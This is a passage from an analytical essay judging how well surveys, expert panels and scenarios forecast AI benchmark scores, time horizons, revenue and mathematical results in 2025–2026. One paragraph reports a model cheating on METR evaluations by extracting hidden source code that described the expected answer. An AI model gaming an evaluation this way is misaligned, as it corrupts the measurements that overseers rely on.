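The participants also expected companies to spend much less on AI than other analysts did. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million, whereas Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and experts by 6% to 20%, compared with Epoch AI's range of 34% to 91%. The tournament's forecast for the most expensive run by 2024 was already inaccurate when *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* appeared.

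The experts started with much higher forecasts of training costs and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The cost forecasts may help explain the low benchmark forecasts, because people who expect budgets to level off have less reason to expect large gains in scores.

### Benchmarks and other measures of progress

Forecasters underpredicted progress on benchmarks, but not on every other measure of AI progress. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. The questions covered periods of six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Between 25 and 100 people had forecast on each.

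Open Philanthropy took Metaculus' combined forecast when each question closed and found the percentile at which the outcome fell. Over all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread about evenly, as they would be for unbiased forecasts, but this overall result combines errors in opposite directions.

| Kind of question | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Progress underpredicted |
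| Compute | Total power of the 500 fastest supercomputers | Progress overpredicted |
| Publications | New papers in a field of machine learning | Progress overpredicted |
| Economic | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overpredicted, possibly by chance |

Anyone could have sorted the questions by subject before knowing the answers, so the forecaster's dilemma doesn't apply here. The differences between the benchmark questions and the compute and publication questions were also too large to attribute to chance.

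One interpretation is that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world lag behind, but Open Philanthropy's analyst doubted this. Scientists mostly use the top supercomputers for numerical simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips on which developers train AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. If questions about supercomputers and paper counts are poor measures of AI progress, errors on them can't offset the errors on benchmarks. The errors on these questions are still evidence against the idea that the Metaculus crowd underestimated everything to do with AI.

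The forecasts were also not very good overall. Their average log score (higher is better, and a uniform guess gets zero) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far too optimistic, with the outcome more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. Forecasts made further ahead did no worse than the others.

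Earlier Metaculus records don't show underprediction. Top forecasters and AI safety experts answered a smaller series of questions in late 2019 and early 2020, and the 34 that had resolved showed no evidence of bias. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress than occurred. The clear shortfalls are in benchmark forecasts, and the largest date from 2022 onwards.

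### Were AI researchers too slow or about right?

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 352 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They gave the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, including folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker.

Seven years later, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged that these forecasts had been "just right". By his count, six milestones had arrived before the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue, and only one result was outside the researchers' intervals. (They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.)

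Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reached a similar conclusion in February 2023. It added up the researchers' probabilities for all 32 milestones and found that they had expected about nine to be reached by then, while ten had been. This method is better than counting early and late arrivals when many forecasts are still open, because in 2023 a milestone forecast for 2026 could be early but couldn't yet be late.

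The researchers' Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (coded as 1 or 0), was 0.21. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29), which suggests the overall pace of their forecasts was about right.

But these scores depend on some debatable judgements. One milestone was to beat the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft. An AI system had beaten professionals more than half the time, but it had beaten the best player only when that player was heavily restricted. After readers objected, Rethink Priorities changed its verdict on this milestone from met to unmet, and on another, about explaining moves in a game, from unmet to met. The two changes worsened the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

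Alexander counted the history essay as done in 2023, while Rethink Priorities did not, because teachers had given AI essays poor grades. Alexander's own tables are also inconsistent, since AI is listed as having matched humans at transcribing speech in the table for the 2016 survey but not in the one for the 2022 survey.

The survey's wording makes the forecasts harder to judge. Grace asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. A judge can see what laboratories have done, but not everything they could do, so Rethink Priorities thought its count of ten was probably too low and gave a range of 7 to 15. At the upper end of that range, the researchers' forecasts would look clearly too slow.

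Grace's phrasing also affected the answers. When she asked how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of being able to write a top-forty song, the median answer was ten, but when she asked for the probability within ten years, the median was 27.5%. Someone scoring the probabilities might find the same researchers too pessimistic.

Planned Obsolescence accepts that the 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, but notes that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in language and programming, and slower in games and robotics. As in the Metaculus tournament, the forecasts were good on average partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

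Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same questions and about 740 respondents, most of them new. In Alexander's 2023 scorecard for this survey, nine milestones arrived early and none late, but none could have been late yet because the earliest median forecast was 2024. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of arriving, which is stronger evidence against the forecasts. If all 32 forecasts were calibrated, only about three milestones should ever arrive that early.

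AI had already reached some of the nine milestones when the survey asked about them. Three judges agreed that a poker program had met the World Series milestone in 2019, yet the researchers' median forecast was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood the question. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that, in the judges' view, ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

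Alexander suspects that the earlier success was partly luck. Between the two surveys, the median forecast date moved back by about three years, although six years had passed. If researchers tend to say that a moderately hard task is five to ten years away whenever they are asked, their forecasts will look accurate when a survey is well timed but badly wrong if it is taken a few years later. The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones also had almost no correlation (between 0.1 and 0.2) with the order in which it did.

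The favourable verdict on the 2016 survey also depended on judging it in early 2023, when its longest forecasts were still unresolved. The median respondent in 2016 expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2037. AI had done so by 2026, the year it solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The 2016 forecast was 40 years too late, and the 2022 forecast was 11 years too late.

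## How have forecasts for 2025 and 2026 fared?

The AI Digest survey gives the most complete recent record, because all of its questions were about the end of 2025 and nearly all have been settled. According to Epoch AI, 73% of its 421 respondents claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, and four in five of those had five years of it or less. Three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform humans at every task would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction. They probably expected faster progress than almost anyone else, so if their forecasts were too low, most people's would have been too.

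They forecast the record scores on five benchmarks. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Benchmark | Record at launch | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
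| Cybench | 35% | unchanged | 62% | 82% | +20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | unchanged | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |

Two of the starting scores, for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, rose because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The slightly higher RE-Bench record belonged to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The organisers updated the survey's figures several weeks after it launched, so some respondents were reasoning from 55% on SWE-bench Verified when the record was already 71.7%, but the median forecast was still too high.

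On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the mean error was about +6.5 points, or +2.1 without Cybench. The Hypermind forecasters of 2021 had a mean error of +11.6 points, or +3.0 without their worst benchmark. The newer forecasts were more accurate even though scores rose a lot in 2025, but in both sets one benchmark accounts for most of the underprediction.

Small decisions about measurement could change this result. When Epoch AI first published its analysis, the OSWorld record stood at 66.3%, and the later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error. The RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher and made the forecast's underestimate larger.

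The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The starting and final scores also came from different testers. The 24% starting score came from OpenAI's own test of o3, whereas Epoch AI, whose tests determined the outcome, measured at most 18.7% for that model. The record rose by 22 percentage points during the year on Epoch AI's tests, but by less than 17 according to the survey's figures.

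Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each question. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the share expected from calibrated forecasters. The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Only 127 to 149 people gave a valid interval for each benchmark, and they may have been more careful than the other respondents. Five outcomes from one year are also too few to establish that anyone is calibrated.

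Forecasts of AI's effects outside the benchmarks were less accurate. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, and only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals included the actual figure.

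By contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose to about 0.6%.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no result. Their forecasts implied about 1.5 increases across the three categories, so three is not very surprising.

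Respondents who expected faster AI progress overall were not more accurate. Those who thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their accuracy scores were slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The expert panel

LEAP's panelists expected much less AI progress than AI Digest's respondents. Murphy and colleagues reported in late 2025 that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. Several of those forecasts now look much too low.

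| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below 32% for most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Median expert 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast is the most striking. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the other panelists' forecasts. The record reached 40% by the end of 2025. The AI Digest respondents had predicted that 40% with less information than the panelists, who were forecasting a date a year later. Todd also predicted 97% for 2030, and AI came close to that score more than three years early.

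LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert, answering in November or December 2025, expected the record on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the panel's average.

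A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test was small. It had 15 hard problems, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two of them. When the panelists answered, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was five times the previous record but only two more than the earlier models had solved between them. If we treat the problems as a random sample, a score of five out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The forecast was too low, but it is less clear how much the experts had underestimated the underlying ability.

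The time-horizon forecasts now look low for a different reason. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians. Most panelists could not have known the result when they answered, so they can hardly be blamed for not accounting for it.

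Even so, the medians imply a slow pace. The record would have to double about every 216 days to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for METR's 50% horizon at around 210 days historically, but at about 135 days in 2025. METR finds very similar trends at the two success rates. At the 2025 pace, 1.5 hours would become 5.6 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9, and in October he thought this was on track.

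Forecasts of AI's use in the economy were closer. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their revenue had already reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

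### Cotra's time-horizon forecast

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, so she has a good recent record. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

She explained her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The longest horizon in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up.

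About five weeks after the forecast, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Cotra gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours. By 5 March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, and she guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours at the end of the year if METR could still measure them.

The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That point is hard to estimate when a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because there are few failures to fit the curve to. METR's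 suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Nearly all of the range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles was above that threshold.

By June, cheating was also complicating measurement. METR (2026) detected it more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

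METR published new results on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

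If a working week means 40 hours and the success rate is 50%, the result is at Cotra's 80th percentile. She had given a result at least that high about a 20% chance, so her forecast was somewhat low, but the miss was fairly ordinary. Her March revision may turn out worse, this time by being too high. Going from 40 to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the reported pace, and less than six weeks of the year remained when METR published. A much stronger model could still close the gap.

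The 40-hour measurement could be wrong because of errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could therefore correspond to a true horizon of anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The lower figure is below Cotra's median, and the higher one is far above her 80th percentile.

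Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, but elsewhere difficulty rose almost linearly. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated from the easier range might have overpredicted later progress, but the trend since then has been faster.

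### The open problems in mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics were too slow by the widest margin. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that included a question about when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem. The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

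LEAP asked a similar question a year before the result. Its *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

An early success doesn't refute that answer, since the experts thought success more likely than not by 2040. But the answer suggests they gave a low chance to success this soon. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have put less than that on the first year and more on the later ones. Todd himself gave 7% for the period up to December 2027 and calls this "woefully off". He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers might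 be much easier than having new ideas.

A few people predicted this kind of AI progress. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who did so in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The misses on the Olympiad medal, the FrontierMath scores and the open problems aren't independent, because all three depended on AI systems getting better at long mathematical arguments. But the misses were large enough to be hard to dismiss. On one question, which the researchers answered less than two years before the event, their median forecast was 28 years too late.

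### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost any other published forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress was 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, which means a year of predicted progress took about a year and a half. By their later estimate of 75%, it would have taken 16 months.

The scenario overshot most on SWE-bench Verified. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, it predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a rise less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

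The overall percentage depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category of prediction equally gave 58% to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The result for the time horizon depends on the forecast used for comparison. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying model.

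Todd adds that *AI 2027* described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. When a long delay is more likely than an equally large speed-up, the most likely date comes before the median, so events will usually happen later than the most likely date. Some of the shortfall is therefore little evidence against their median forecast.

The same forecasters moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had progressed faster than they expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

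The third change was much larger. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times also plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged the same measure to be behind it. *AI 2027* thus expected too much progress on one coding benchmark in 2025 and, if METR is right, too little acceleration in AI research by late 2026.

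Others who expected very fast progress in 2025 also overestimated it. Greenblatt had found some reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst wrote that the FrontierMath record would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought a forecast of 75% wasn't unreasonable. The record at the end of the year was 40.7%.

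Metaculus posed an even bolder question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which drew 293 forecasters and resolved as No. The record score was above 85% by September 2026, so anyone confident of a Yes was off by less than nine months.

Company leaders often make this kind of error. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses include Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk of xAI on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce that year. (The fourth, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.)

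Todd judges the leaders less harshly because he considers how late their predictions were. By his rule of thumb, things they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, but it may still be closer than an expert's forecast that put the event several years too late. The ledger's compilers also choose the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than the medians the same people would give if asked.

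Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even forecasts that did well on benchmarks greatly overstated what AI can do at work. He compares them with internal OpenAI and Google figures for the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. For 1 September 2026, an estimate that converts a general index of AI capability into METR's time horizon gave 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's.

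These are different kinds of task. METR uses self-contained problems with clear criteria for success, and its researchers found that AI did worse on messier ones. If METR measured a longer horizon than a forecast predicted, that forecast was too low, regardless of Naam's comparison. But the comparison does count against anyone who took "a 26-hour horizon" to mean that AI would soon do 26-hour jobs in an ordinary office.

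### Counting before the deadline

Many of the forecasts for 2026 remain open until 31 December, which makes an early count misleading. A benchmark record can't fall, so we know a forecast of the year-end record is too low as soon as a system scores above the forecast, but we can't know it was too high until the year ends.

If ten of 20 such forecasts will turn out too low and the other ten too high, AI systems may have beaten six of the low ones by September. Someone who counts only the settled cases will then report six underpredictions and no overpredictions, although the full list is balanced. Questions about whether AI will do something by 2040 have the same problem, because they can resolve early only as Yes.

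Todd's October 2026 scorecard is exposed to this problem because its questions about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and revenue all concerned the end of 2026. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' combined revenue may yet turn out too high, but we won't know for certain until the year ends. The AI Digest questions had already reached their deadline, which is a reason to give their smaller errors more weight.

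However, waiting until December won't make the forecasts that AI has already beaten any more accurate. The LiveCodeBench Pro record reached the experts' median for 2030 almost five years early. The remaining questions can still show how typical such misses were.

The tilt can be in the opposite direction for public predictions with short deadlines. The company leaders' claims about 2025 have expired and count as failures, while six of the ledger's 11 predictions are still open, and three of those are on track. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait could also make Todd's 7% for the end of 2027 and Mayland's 2% look like good forecasts.

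## Does the record look like the record of an optimal forecaster?

Across many questions, an optimal forecaster's forecasts vary less than the outcomes, and outcomes rise by one point on average for each point the forecasts rise. The errors average zero, both overall and within any group of questions that someone could have picked out beforehand. The AI Digest survey for 2025 is the easiest record to check for these properties.

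### Spread and mean in the 2025 survey

Four of the survey's five benchmarks have percentage scores, so we can compare their gains. Each gain below is measured from the record that respondents saw when the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.0 | 25.9 | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 27.0 | 47.0 | +20.0 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 | +12.6 |
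| FrontierMath | 38.0 | 38.7 | +0.7 |
| Mean | 33.4 | 39.9 | +6.55 |
| Standard deviation | 4.7 | 10.2 | 12.1 |

The forecast gains had less than half the spread of the actual gains, which fits the variance bound. The ratio of their variances is 22 to 105, or about a fifth. An optimal forecaster who could foresee a fifth of the variation in gains would produce the same ratio.

But so might somebody who had no idea which benchmarks would jump and guessed a number in the thirties for all of them. We can tell the two apart by checking whether the benchmarks with higher forecasts gained more, and here they didn't. Respondents expected the largest gain on FrontierMath and the smallest on Cybench, but the largest gain was on OSWorld, with Cybench just behind. The correlation between forecast and actual gains was −0.19, and the correlation between their rankings was exactly zero. Forecasting the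 same 33.4-point gain for every benchmark would have cut the mean squared error from 152 to 122.

A forecaster can fail in this way and still have a mean error of zero. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* notes that randomly reassigning a set of forecasts to different items leaves the overall average unchanged. Reassigning these four gains at random would have lowered the mean squared error to 138 on average.

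That apparently damning result depends on the starting scores, some of which were out of date. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the Cybench record was 35% because they didn't know a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024. They excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 because it was the best of five attempts at each problem.

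The table below repeats the comparison with different starting scores. The slope is the one from the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, which should be 1.

| Starting scores | Spread of forecasts | Spread of outcomes | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first shown to respondents | 4.7 | 10.2 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| With o3's announced scores | 9.4 | 20.2 | 0.92 | 1.99 |
| With the corrections above, and 24% for FrontierMath | 9.1 | 15.0 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
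| None (final scores compared directly) | 19.7 | 19.4 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

All four rows use the same forecasts and outcomes, yet one row makes the respondents look worse than chance and another makes them look almost perfectly optimal. In the last row, the forecasts vary slightly more than the outcomes, which shouldn't happen in a large sample of optimal forecasts. Four benchmarks are too few for this test. If we drew two sets of four numbers from the same normal distribution, one set's variance would be at least 4.7 times the other's (the ratio in the first row) nearly a quarter of the time.

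The average shortfall of 6.55 points is more reliable in one respect, because the starting score cancels out of the error. But it is small compared with the scatter of the errors, which have a standard deviation of 12.1 points. The standard error of their mean is therefore 12.1/√4, or about 6. An unbiased forecaster with independent, normally distributed errors would have a mean at least this far from zero more than a third of the time. A shortfall of this size would need about 14 independent benchmarks to reach two standard errors.

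Part of the shortfall may come from the outdated figures. If respondents had added the same 27 points to Cybench's true record of 45%, they would have forecast 72%, and the mean error would have been about 4 points. Making the same correction for SWE-bench Verified would have raised a forecast that was already too high, and brought the mean error down to 2.3 points. (This overcorrects somewhat, because later respondents saw a newer SWE-bench figure.)

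The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath also combines two quite different forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that 138 people forecast before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% had already passed the first group's median for the end of 2025. Epoch AI put that median "around 30% below" the outcome of 40.7%, so it must mean 30 percentage points, which makes the forecast about 11%. On the same reading, the later group's median was about 51%. Using only the early FrontierMath forecasts would raise the survey's mean error to about 14 points, and using only the later ones would lower it to about 4.

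### Calibration in the 2022 tournament

For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, we can test calibration instead. The Forecasting Research Institute published four probabilities each for the superforecasters and the domain experts. If these are tail probabilities, each group's should average about 50% if the group was well calibrated. The superforecasters' averaged 9.7% and the domain experts' 24.6%.

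A standard way to combine such results is Fisher's method, which multiplies the probabilities together. The superforecasters' four figures have a product, q, of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031. Calibrated forecasters will often have small products too, so we need the chance of one this small. For four independent outcomes, it is

q × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln q.

For the superforecasters, L is 10.4 and the chance is 0.008. The domain experts' figures multiply to 0.0020, which gives an L of 6.2 and a chance of 0.13. At the usual 5% threshold, the superforecasters fail the test and the experts pass.

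Fisher's method gives a lot of weight to the smallest probabilities, such as the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad. Another test uses the sum of the probabilities. If four tail probabilities are independent and calibrated, the chance that they add up to s or less is s⁴/24, for s up to 1. The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.389, and the chance of a total that low is 0.001. The experts' add up to 0.985, for which the chance is 0.04, so they narrowly fail this test. Someone who chose between the two tests after seeing the results could get either verdict on the experts, but the superforecasters fail both.

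If the published figures aren't tail probabilities, neither calculation works.

### How many errors are there really?

Both tests assume that the four outcomes are independent, but they aren't. GPT-4 was behind the 2023 records on both MATH and MMLU. Failing to anticipate one unusually capable model is a single mistake, but it leads to a forecast error on every benchmark where that model does well.

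To see how much this matters, suppose there are n errors with the same variance, σ², and that every pair of them has a correlation of r. The variance of their mean is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If n forecast errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, compared with σ²/n if they were independent. The average is therefore only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent errors, a number statisticians call the effective sample size. With 20 errors and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 20/10.5, or about two.

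| Number of errors | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding benchmarks soon stops helping, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between benchmarks. A single year could provide the equivalent of 14 independent benchmarks only if r were about 0.07 or less.

The correlation is probably higher than that. Epoch AI suggests that the survey's five benchmarks may partly measure one underlying capability, since models that do well on some tend to do well on the others. Its *epoch impact report 2025* describes an index that combines each model's scores from over three dozen benchmarks into a single number, and reports that this number predicts benchmark scores well.

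However, correlated scores don't necessarily mean correlated errors. Scores on two benchmarks might rise together along a trend that everyone expected, while the remaining surprises are unrelated. The 2025 errors ranged from −7 to +20 points, which might suggest that the surprises were mostly separate, but one year of errors isn't enough to tell, because a shock that raised all four scores equally would change the mean error without changing the spread. If r were 0.5, the standard error of the 2025 mean would be about 13.5 points instead of 6, and a shortfall of 6.55 points would be unremarkable.

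We can redo the tournament test with the correlation included. One way is to convert each tail probability to the matching point on a standard normal curve (2.3% becomes −2.0, for example), add the four points, and compare the total with what chance would produce.

| Correlation between outcomes | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

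So the domain experts' forecasts are compatible with good calibration at any of these correlations. The superforecasters' forecasts look poorly calibrated if the four outcomes were only moderately correlated. But if all four depended on the same advance, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly about one time in 12.

Having more forecasters doesn't make up for having so few outcomes. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave 684 valid intervals for the benchmarks, but there were only five outcomes to check them against. When the AI 2027 team graded their scenario, they noticed that it had overpredicted SWE-bench Verified in 2025, just as the survey had. Both forecasts were about the same slow year on the same benchmark, so they aren't two independent examples of excessive optimism.

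*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated, so people who expected a lot of progress on one indicator tended to expect it on others. They seem to have had a general view of how fast AI was moving. If that view was wrong, it would have pushed many of their forecasts in the same direction.

Measurement is another source of shared error. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled 71 quantitative results on leading AI systems and found that 52 of them came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the 71 results came from the equivalent of 1.85 equally represented sources. The calculation differs from the one for correlated errors, but the worry is similar, because a flaw in METR's tasks or curve-fitting could affect all 52 results at once.

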